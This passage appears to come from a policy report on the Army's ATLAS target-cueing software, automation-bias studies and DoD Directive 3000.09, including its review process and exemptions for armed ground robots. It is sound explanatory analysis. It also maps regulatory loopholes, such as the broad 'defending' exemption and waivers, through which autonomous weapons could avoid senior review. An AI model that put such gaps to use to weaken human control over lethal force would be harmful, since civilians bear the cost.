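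Later tests mostly concerned the interface. By October 2020 more than 40 soldiers had tried the system, mostly in a virtual version and none with live ammunition. According to Snyder's *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (2021), when soldiers selected a picture in the virtual prototype, the system moved their view to the possible target, and they easily lost track of where they had been searching. A gunner who has lost track of their own search is more likely to follow the system's next cue instead. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its previous position. Soldiers used ATLAS again in a mock battle in November 2022, where it demonstrated target acquisition, tracking and reporting, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023). None of these accounts gives a rate of false alarms or misses. In August 2025 an Army program lead who was putting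 similar software on small drones said that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded" (Lafontaine, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, 2025).

### Fifty-nine cues

ATLAS has no published error rates, so we use invented ones to illustrate what a soldier would face. They do not describe any Army system.

Suppose a robot's camera passes over 1,000 objects in a day, and 10 of them are hostile. The software catches 95% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That sounds like good software. On average it would produce the following:

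| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The soldier gets about 59 cues, of which only 9.5, or 16%, point to hostile objects. The software classifies 95% of the objects it sees correctly, but harmless objects are so much more common than hostile ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false cues than correct ones. If half of the 1,000 objects were hostile, 95% of the same software's cues would be correct.

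A soldier facing the 59 cues therefore has to refuse most of them. Reviewing all 59 at five seconds each takes about five minutes, which is manageable if the cues arrive evenly through the day. But if 12 arrive in one minute during an attack, the soldier has five seconds for each and no time for anything else, including looking for enemies the software missed.

But the same numbers show why the Army wants the software. A soldier would need 83 minutes of unbroken attention to examine all 1,000 objects at five seconds each. With cueing, the soldier could spend 30 seconds on each of the 59 and finish in half an hour. Whether the software leads to more careful or hastier decisions depends a lot on how the Army uses the time saved.

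### Do people refuse bad suggestions?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error: acting on a wrong cue, and failing to act because no cue appeared.

The best-known military case of the first kind involves Patriot missile crews. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew decided to fire and killed both airmen, so human authorization did not prevent the error. On April 2 another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

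People can also err by rejecting a machine that is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. We can't tell from either case how often such errors happen. Measuring that requires experiments, and few of them involve soldiers.

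The most alarming results come from civilians. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants could change their answer and decided whether to launch a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Because their first answers were usually right, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

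The participants had no way to check, because the symbol was gone, they were unsure of their memory, and nobody told them how they were doing. It is not foolish to listen to a second opinion in that position, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The experiment best models a gunner who saw a target briefly before it drove behind a barn. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

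In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 West Point cadets responded to advice they could check for themselves. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could revise their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where all the features needed were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

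They tentatively attribute the cadets' better result to military education and training with AI. Skill at the task could also explain it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had found that people who did better in practice were generally less likely to change their answers. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, in conditions quite different from those a sergeant faces under fire.

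Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. If the Army tells gunners that a system has passed its tests, they will probably believe it, so the tests should resemble the place where they are fighting.

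The study also appears to show that people refused correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes rounds in which the person and the AI had agreed from the start. If so, the study overstates how often people turned down good advice and understates how often they gave in when a mistaken AI contradicted them.

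If a soldier approved 8.3% of the 49.5 false cues in the example, about four harmless objects would come under fire, against at most nine or ten hostile ones. The number of harmless objects would rise to about nine at the public's rate of 18.2%, and to about 29 at the 58.3% rate of Holbrook's laboratory group. These figures are not forecasts, because the tasks behind the rates are too different from gunnery, but they do show that a modest tendency to accept the machine's cues can lead to many deaths when most of those cues are false.

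Fatigue is another problem. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions, three of them with software that circled possible targets. They pressed "Accept" or "Reject" for each circle, a task close to the soldier's but without the time pressure. As they tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. A tired gunner might approve targets about as accurately as before but be worse at telling which approvals to recheck. We can't credit the software with the steady accuracy, because nobody did a late-night session without it.

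The way software presents its cues also affects errors. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that wrong cues led people to report more cancers that were not there, and that people relied too heavily on cues that appeared automatically. Presenting the cues differently, in a "confirm" mode, had a miss rate of 21%, compared with 32% for an "interactive" mode, with no increase in false alarms. Cancer screening resembles watching the tree line in that real targets are rare, but the images are still and the person searching them is not under fire.

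### Judgment or formality

Critics say that with this kind of software the soldier's approval can become a formality. The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist, and they’ve been here a very long time* calls the human in ATLAS "ethical cover" for what is almost entirely a mechanical act. Russell argues that people should actively identify targets instead of waiting for the machine to do it, because they understand the whole situation better. He asks how well the software would do in the parking lot of a truck stop, where people and vehicles move unpredictably and close together. A soldier who had watched that parking lot for ten minutes would know which truck had just unloaded vegetables, while a soldier working through a list of pictures might not.

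The Army's engineers reply that the software helps the soldier spot targets, and Reago compared it to another soldier in the tank. Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, argued in Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) that soldiers under extreme stress may make more mistakes than a properly programmed robot. The Vincennes incident makes this plausible. ATLAS also turns the gun toward an object before the soldier decides whether to fire, so the soldier can study the object through the gun sight, the most detailed sensor available. An unaided gunner still searching for the enemy may never see the object in that detail.

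Settling this would require comparing how many mistakes soldiers make with and without the software on the same scenes. The experiments on automation bias mostly measure what happens when a machine gives bad advice, and they leave out the enemies people would have overlooked or the civilians they would have misjudged on their own. The Army could run the comparison, since its laboratory at Fort Belvoir already shows identical images to many soldiers and scores their answers, as Snyder describes. Until it publishes such results, neither side can show that the software makes soldiers' decisions better or worse overall.

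The evidence suggests that approval works best as a check when the soldier can see the features that distinguish a friend from an enemy, has time to look, and has practiced enough to trust what they see. It is more likely to become a formality when the picture is poor or the cues come faster than the soldier can examine them. Commanders can also make it a formality. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization is at fault even if the individual soldier has no bias.

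Better software would not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the false alarm rate in our example drops from 5% to 0.5%. The soldier now gets about 14 cues, and two-thirds of them point to hostile targets. If the soldier responds by approving every cue, about five harmless objects come under fire, slightly more than the four that come under fire when a careful soldier uses the worse software.

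Design and training can counter this. The ATLAS engineers listed four safeguards: crews could switch the software off, would train mainly to search for targets themselves, could add or delete objects on the software's list, and would make the final identification through the gun sight. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, said a yellow label would encourage more caution than bright red cross-hairs, especially if soldiers knew they would answer to a court-martial for every civilian killed. These measures are sensible, but training crews to search for themselves helps less on a robot, because a remote gunner can't look out of a hatch and has only the same sensors as the software.

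Soldiers may also be more skeptical of software on some questions than on others. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received advice from an AI on military moral dilemmas often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. That is mildly reassuring, but a cue on a gunner's screen looks more like a fact about what is behind the tree line than like moral advice, and Holbrook's participants were quick to accept what a machine told them about facts.

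Approval is hardest to defend as judgment when it covers several targets at once. Jette described a system that proposes five targets and a sequence, after which a person confirms the list and the gun engages all five. He called this "on the loop", although the gun could still attack only what the person had approved. Russell objected that the algorithm would then be making the recognition and firing decisions. Jette answered that the person would see an image of each target and could analyze it themselves. In the first example, 16% of the software's cues are hostile, so the chance that five cues picked at random are all hostile is about 1 in 10,000. A soldier who approved such a list without inspecting each picture would almost certainly authorize fire on something harmless.

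## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 require of an armed ground robot?

The directive requires the Army to design an armed robot so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Army must also test the robot, train its operators and have lawyers review it. But no provision requires a soldier to approve each shot, so a robot that picks its own targets could comply. A soldier who confirms five targets at a glance keeps the Army's promise of a human in the loop but may not exercise the level of judgment the directive requires.

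The directive's current edition dates from January 2023, though the president ordered an update in June 2026. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) says the 2023 edition clarifies the 2012 edition more than it changes policy. Neither edition bans any type of weapon.

### The human judgment standard

The main requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a, is that both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over "the use of ..." The wording is broad. It requires the weapon's developers to make that judgment possible. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, an officer who sends a robot on a mission may supply some of the judgment. "The use of force" can mean an attack on a position as well as a single burst from a machine gun.

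Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, confirms that the drafters intentionally left out any mention of a human in the loop. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for arms-control talks in Geneva, describes the directive's wording as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

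Horowitz illustrates the standard with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. Like Patriot and Aegis, it has an automatic mode for attacks too large for people to handle. In his account, the commander exercises judgment by authorizing the gun's use, and the operator by turning on the automatic mode. He considers an autonomous tank a harder case because it could meet many different targets and circumstances. He expects that, without big advances in AI, such a tank would have a narrow mission and a lot of human oversight.

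Military officers have misread the policy too. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defenses against drones told reporters that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong."

In one respect the standard requires more than a human in the loop. The United States paper describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends. This operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force", and the same could be true of a gunner who approves 12 cues in a minute. The paper adds that automation can improve judgment by relieving the operator of basic tasks, which is the best argument for aided target recognition.

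The standard applies to design, but the directive also regulates use. Paragraph 1.2.b requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that separate law and policy keep humans involved on the battlefield, and that the directive has nothing to do with it. Paragraph 1.2.b makes that a slight overstatement, although it mostly points to rules that exist elsewhere.

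### Who selected the target?

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its glossary defines *target selection* as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The three categories of weapon follow from that:

- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
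- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The glossary defines an operator as a person, so software that picks a target cannot count as the operator.

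A soldier can select several vehicles at once if they form a *specific target group*. The 2012 edition used this term without defining it. The 2023 edition defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank qualifies. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new edition because it helps settle what an autonomous weapon is.

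Applied to an armed ground robot, the definitions give these results:

| The soldier's order | What the robot does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this vehicle on the screen | Tracks it, times the shot and fires | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack the four tanks now at the ford | Finds and attacks those four | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack any tank of this model on the road, while I watch | Picks its own targets, but the soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
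| Attack any tank of this model on the road, with no one able to intervene | Picks its own targets | Autonomous |

The second and third orders may sound alike on the radio, but in the second the soldier has seen four tanks and decided to attack them, while in the third the soldier has described a kind of object and the robot decides which vehicles fit the description. The same distinction separates the two upper levels of Kongsberg's patent. The fourth level is semi-autonomous because the soldier approves a particular target, and the fifth is autonomous because the soldier may approve a whole class of objects.

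Supervision also has to be fast enough to prevent unacceptable damage. Suppose a soldier needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and the radio link adds 0.5 seconds in total. A gun that fires 10 rounds a second will have fired 20 by the time the order to stop arrives. If those rounds are hitting a farmer's truck, it is hard to see how the robot meets the definition of an operator-supervised weapon.

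It is still sometimes unclear which targets belong to a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A ground robot would face the same problem, probably more often, because it may take longer than 20 minutes to reach its target. If its software can't tell the original tanks from others of the same model, the robot is in effect attacking any tank of that model. The safest reading is that it should then ask the soldier for authorization again.

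The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what people *intend* it to do, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. An RCV with the necessary software could likewise be semi-autonomous only because of a setting and an order. An outside observer could not tell from the hardware which category the robot was in, yet the category affects whether it needs senior Pentagon approval.

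The categories also indicate little about how well the soldier judged, which only the human judgment standard addresses. A soldier who confirms a list of five pictures has selected five individual targets, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if the soldier barely looked at the pictures.

### Duties that apply to every armed robot

Most of the directive's other duties apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive does not discuss particular robots, so the statements below about the RCV are inferences.

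**Testing.** Paragraph 1.2.a.(1) and Section 3 require realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For an RCV, this should mean an opposing force that may jam the radio, set out decoys, hide tanks under nets, and change its methods after seeing how the robot behaves. The 2021 firing at Fort Dix was a test from a much earlier stage of development. Testers also have to look for unexpected behavior and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Changes made after initial operational testing require further tests of the safety features. For example, if the Army retrained the target recognition software after an enemy began disguising tanks as trucks, it would have to check that the update had not weakened the robot's safeguards.

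The 2012 edition required measures to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, while paragraph 1.2.a.(1) of the current edition requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch agrees. The practical difference may be small, because Section 3 still uses "ensure" when describing the purpose of the tests, and no amount of testing can prove that a gun will never hit the wrong vehicle.

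Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from the operator. Scharre notes that the geographic limit is new and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place. The directive does not specify a number of minutes or meters. For an RCV, a soldier's approval to fire on a vehicle at the tree line should lapse if the robot loses sight of the target for too long, or if the target drives into a village outside the agreed area. Kongsberg's patented software similarly checks whether approval came soon enough.

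Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) of the directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and these should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. An RCV gunner would need to know whether touching a picture only turns the gun or also permits it to fire. The same paragraph requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and transparent feedback on the system's status. A gunner responsible for four robots should be able to see which gun the trigger controls, which guns are armed, and how old each video picture is. The status light in Kongsberg's emergency stop is a simple example of such feedback because it shows what the robot actually received.

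Paragraph 1.2.a.(2) also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre points out that this is often difficult with deep neural networks, which now do much target recognition. The Army could record every cue, the image behind it and the soldier's response, so that investigators could later reconstruct the events that led a robot to fire on a tractor, but explaining why the network misclassified the tractor as a tank would be much harder.

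Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) requires the Army to certify that it has trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. Under paragraph 2.9.b.(8), training must also teach operators and commanders the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy may do to it. An RCV gunner should therefore learn how often the software mislabels farm vehicles and how jamming the link degrades the picture. The United States paper traces this emphasis on training to studies of accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns, which found that better training could have prevented many operator errors.

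Paragraph 2.9.c requires lawyers to review the purchase or modification of these weapons for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Because modifications also need review, a review of an RCV with a machine gun would probably not cover a later version with a Javelin missile, or one whose software proposes people, not just vehicles, as targets.

Once a robot is in service, paragraph 2.12.a requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, to use it in keeping with its design, testing, training and approval. A commander could not let an RCV approved as semi-autonomous pick its own targets just because the enemy had started jamming.

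These duties apply even if the Army calls a robot a prototype. The directive's glossary defines *fielding* as making a weapon available for operational use by any acquisition route, and it specifically includes prototyping efforts. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. If the Army sent three experimental robots to a war today, as it did with SWORDS in 2007, it would be fielding them under this definition.

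### Unintended engagements and failures

The directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to an *unintended engagement*, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The United States paper gives the accidental killing of civilians or friendly forces as an example. An attack on an authorized target can also be unintended if the situation has changed since the authorization, for instance because of a cease-fire.

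The definition is harder to apply when a soldier approves fire on a tractor that the software has labeled a tank. The soldier intended to hit that object, but neither the soldier nor the commander intended to attack a tractor. The purpose of the rule suggests that this should count as an unintended engagement. Otherwise, the robot's worst mistakes could go uncounted whenever they misled the soldier into approving fire.

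The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, while the new one covers force "against" them. In 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that the new wording might leave out indirect harm, such as harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The concern has some basis in the wording, but the new definition still explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

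The directive defines a *failure* as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, software errors, decoys, and the jamming and degraded communications mentioned earlier. So if an enemy fools an RCV's software with a plywood tank, or a confusing screen leads the gunner to arm the wrong robot, the system has failed even though every part works. This definition is useful because it keeps the Army from dismissing such cases as the gunner's fault alone.

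The directive requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The 2023 edition adds that this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A robot that never fired would avoid hitting civilians but could not protect an infantry platoon. Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging may be the right choice for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

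The clarification makes sense for a weapon, but the directive does not define an acceptable level. Paragraph 2.3.b has the Pentagon's research chief oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be. Without a published threshold, readers cannot tell how many mistaken engagements would be too many for an armed robot.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

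Human Rights Watch's main objection, shared by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, is that neither edition of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. Both prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase common in international talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2020) had already called "control" stronger and broader than "judgment", saying it includes the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental act of judging.

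The 2023 edition also dropped several references to control, including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. The Pentagon official explained that people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". But paragraph 1.2.a.(2) still requires designers to guard against unauthorized parties interfering with a weapon.

The United States defends the word "appropriate" in its paper by arguing that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the setting, and even the function within one weapon. A gunner may need to study a truck in a village for a minute, while a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Meier (2016), speaking for the US delegation at the Geneva talks, said in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* that "meaningful human control" was itself subjective, and argued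 that people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of engagement. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

These replies explain why one rule can't fit all weapons, but not why the Pentagon could not set a more definite rule for one kind, such as armed ground robots. A statement to the Geneva talks from CNAS (2016), the think tank where Scharre works, suggests what such a rule might contain. CNAS said people should have enough time, and enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, to decide that an engagement is lawful, and should be able to determine when it should stop. CNAS did not think this required real-time supervision, but a rule along these lines would give testers something to measure, such as how long gunners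 look at each cue and how often they refuse a false one.

"Meaningful human control" is not much more precise than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and applying either standard often leads to the same result. A gunner who approves targets by reflex would fail both. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it openly for targeting.

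The directive and Human Rights Watch disagree most clearly over robots that select their own targets. If a commander ordered an RCV to attack any tank of a certain model in a marked valley for the next hour, the directive could permit it, provided the robot had passed the required tests and reviews. Human Rights Watch would want a treaty to prohibit such an attack unless a person kept meaningful control, and the group probably would not count the commander's order as meaningful control.

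For a robot that attacks only what a soldier selects, the more practical problem is who decides whether the level of human judgment is appropriate. Such a robot does not need senior review, so much of that decision would be made by the Army, which also wants each soldier to control more robots.

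## Which armed ground robots need senior Pentagon approval?

A ground robot needs senior approval if the Army intends it to select its own targets, with exceptions for some kinds of defense and for non-lethal force against equipment. If a soldier selects every target, the Army can develop and field the robot through its ordinary procedures. The size of the gun makes no difference, so even a robot with a 30 mm cannon is exempt if a soldier aims and fires the cannon remotely.

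### What the senior officials check

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, traces this difference to 2018, when the Pentagon split one office into those two. The directive requires approval from all three officials at each review, so any one of them can block the weapon.

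In the first review, which covers designs and plans, officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment when the weapon is used as the Army expects, that engagements will stay within the intended time and area, that the design minimizes failures, and that plans for testing exist. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. The design and the plan for using the weapon must also together account for risks to non-targets, a requirement absent from the 2012 edition. For a robot that attacks tanks in a valley, the Army would presumably have to explain what happens when a tractor drives in.

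By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the robot fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The Army must also have a way to notice when the surroundings, the data or the robot's use have changed enough to cause failures, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

Horowitz describes all this as a simple checklist based on existing rules. That is mostly right, because many of the items repeat duties that also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The main addition is that people outside the Army's own leadership have to agree. This matters because "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a loose standard, and what it requires depends heavily on who applies it.

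A working group supports the officials in both reviews, but it only advises them. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The Army can also ask the group whether a robot needs review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Horowitz calling the group "essentially a clearing house". Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that its usefulness would depend a lot on who sat on it.

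The Army first decides whether its robot needs review, because the directive makes each military department responsible for submitting its own weapons. Under the 2012 edition, a program could go through the whole acquisition process without anyone asking whether its weapon needed review. Paragraph 2.2.b now requires a written record whenever a program decides its weapon is exempt, which Scharre compares to adding a box that officials must check. The record makes the review harder to overlook, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the record. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more clarity about who decides that a review is necessary.

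In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition named the three officials together, which suggests that they had to ask jointly, and it did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 edition drops that last restriction. The practical effect is probably small, because the waiver does not cover the separate legal review under paragraph 2.9.c, the human judgment standard or the testing rules.

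The directive does not define the urgent need that justifies a waiver or limit how long a waiver lasts, and Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. The Army would most want a robot that finds its own targets in wartime, when urgent need is also easiest to argue. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

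### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d lists four kinds of weapon that do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous ones.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They may select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment and not people.
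3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 edition gives some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The second exemption covers defenses such as the Phalanx. The 2023 edition widened it to include "networked" defense, in which the weapon can be some distance from what it protects. Scharre notes that the older rule kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

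The third exemption, which the 2012 edition lacked, matters most for ground robots. Under that edition, a weapon that selected its own targets to protect an uncrewed vehicle needed senior approval. Now the Army can let an RCV's gun select and shoot down incoming drones without approval from the three officials, as long as a soldier supervises and can stop it. The exemption is defensible because a robot far from its crew may have only seconds to react to a drone, and the target is a machine.

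But the third exemption's wording covers much more than defense against incoming drones. The second exemption applies only to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. As Scharre points out, the third has no such limit, though the drafters could have copied it from the line above. This is also odd policy, because the rule is looser for a weapon that protects an unoccupied robot than for one that protects a crewed ship.

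Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", arguing that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. He gave the example of Spot, a robotic dog. If the Army gave Spot an autonomous cannon for self-defense and it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, provided it did not target humans. Tanks usually have people inside, so attacks limited to materiel targets can still kill people.

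"Defending" can also be read more narrowly, since the word ordinarily implies that someone is attacking or about to attack. Paragraph 2.12.c also forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, and a commander who sent a robot into a valley to destroy tanks could hardly call that defense. A robot on reconnaissance that meets a tank at 1,500 meters is harder to classify. The tank could destroy the robot with one shot, so firing first is defensive in a sense, but a robot built to attack would also fire first. The directive's text does not settle which reading is correct, but the narrow one seems closer to what most people mean by "defending", and it would be safer for the Army to adopt it.

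The exemptions also leave a gap for infantry, because soldiers walking beside a robot are neither at an installation nor aboard a vehicle. Read literally, the exemptions let a robot shoot down drones autonomously to protect itself, but not to protect the platoon next to it. The drafters probably did not intend this. The Army might argue that a platoon's defensive position counts as an installation, or that the drones also threaten the robot, but the first argument fails once the platoon starts moving.

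### One robot in five configurations

A flow chart in the Department of Defense directive presents the exemptions as four yes-or-no questions, and a program can skip the review if the answer to any of them is yes. The questions are whether a previous approval covers the weapon or it is intended only for semi-autonomous use; whether it defends crewed platforms or installations; whether it defends uncrewed vehicles; and whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If every answer is no, the senior officials review the weapon, and if they refuse approval, the program may not develop or field it.

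Suppose the Army has one RCV with a machine gun, an anti-tank missile, cameras and target recognition software. In the five configurations below, only the software and the soldier's role change.

| Configuration | Category | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A soldier aims and fires | Semi-autonomous | No | The soldier selects every target |
| (b) Software cues targets and a soldier selects | Semi-autonomous | No | The directive lists cueing among the permitted functions of a semi-autonomous weapon |
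| (c) A soldier selects "the four tanks at the ford" and the robot times its shots | Semi-autonomous | No, but doubtful if the tanks scatter | A particular formation is a specific target group, and software may choose the moment to fire |
| (d) The robot shoots down incoming drones while a soldier supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not | It defends an uncrewed vehicle against materiel targets |
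| (e) The robot searches an area and fires on any tank it recognizes | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if a soldier can stop it in time | Yes | A type of tank is not a specific target group, and the robot is attacking |

Configuration (a) needs no senior review, whether or not the directive applies to it. The directive probably does apply, even though a soldier aims and fires the gun, because its statement of purpose includes remotely operated armed platforms.

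The written rules are clear about configuration (b), but it is more troubling in practice because the soldier's approval can become a formality, and senior officials never examine whether that has happened. Only the Army's own testing and training address that risk.

The problem with (c) arises when the four tanks separate and drive into the trees, as in the drone swarm example from Just Security. If the Army programs the robot to keep searching for those four among any tanks it encounters, the robot is selecting targets, and the Army would have a weak case for claiming the first exemption.

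Whether (d) needs approval depends on details of its design. For the robot to be exempt, the soldier must be able to stop the gun before it does unacceptable damage, which is hard if the engagement lasts two seconds, and the target must be equipment. If the robot traced a drone back to the two people flying it and fired on them, no exemption would apply. If it fired on their empty truck, the Army could perhaps argue that it was still defending the robot.

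Configuration (e) is the clearest case for review, but the third exemption might still exempt it if the Army described the mission as defense. Suppose a soldier supervises the robot, and the order changes from "search the valley for tanks" to "cross the valley and defend yourself against tanks". The robot could run the same software and shoot the same vehicles, but on the broad reading of "defending", the second order would need no senior approval.

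### Modes and software updates

Paragraph 1.2.c treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon. Scharre notes that the 2023 edition added language to make this clear. The rule presumably exists because a crew can change modes in seconds, and if officials considered only the mode that crews normally use, nobody senior would have examined the other one. At the fifth level of operation in Kongsberg's patent, a soldier may approve a whole class of objects. Under the rule, an RCV with that level would need review for it even if its crews used the fourth level on every mission.

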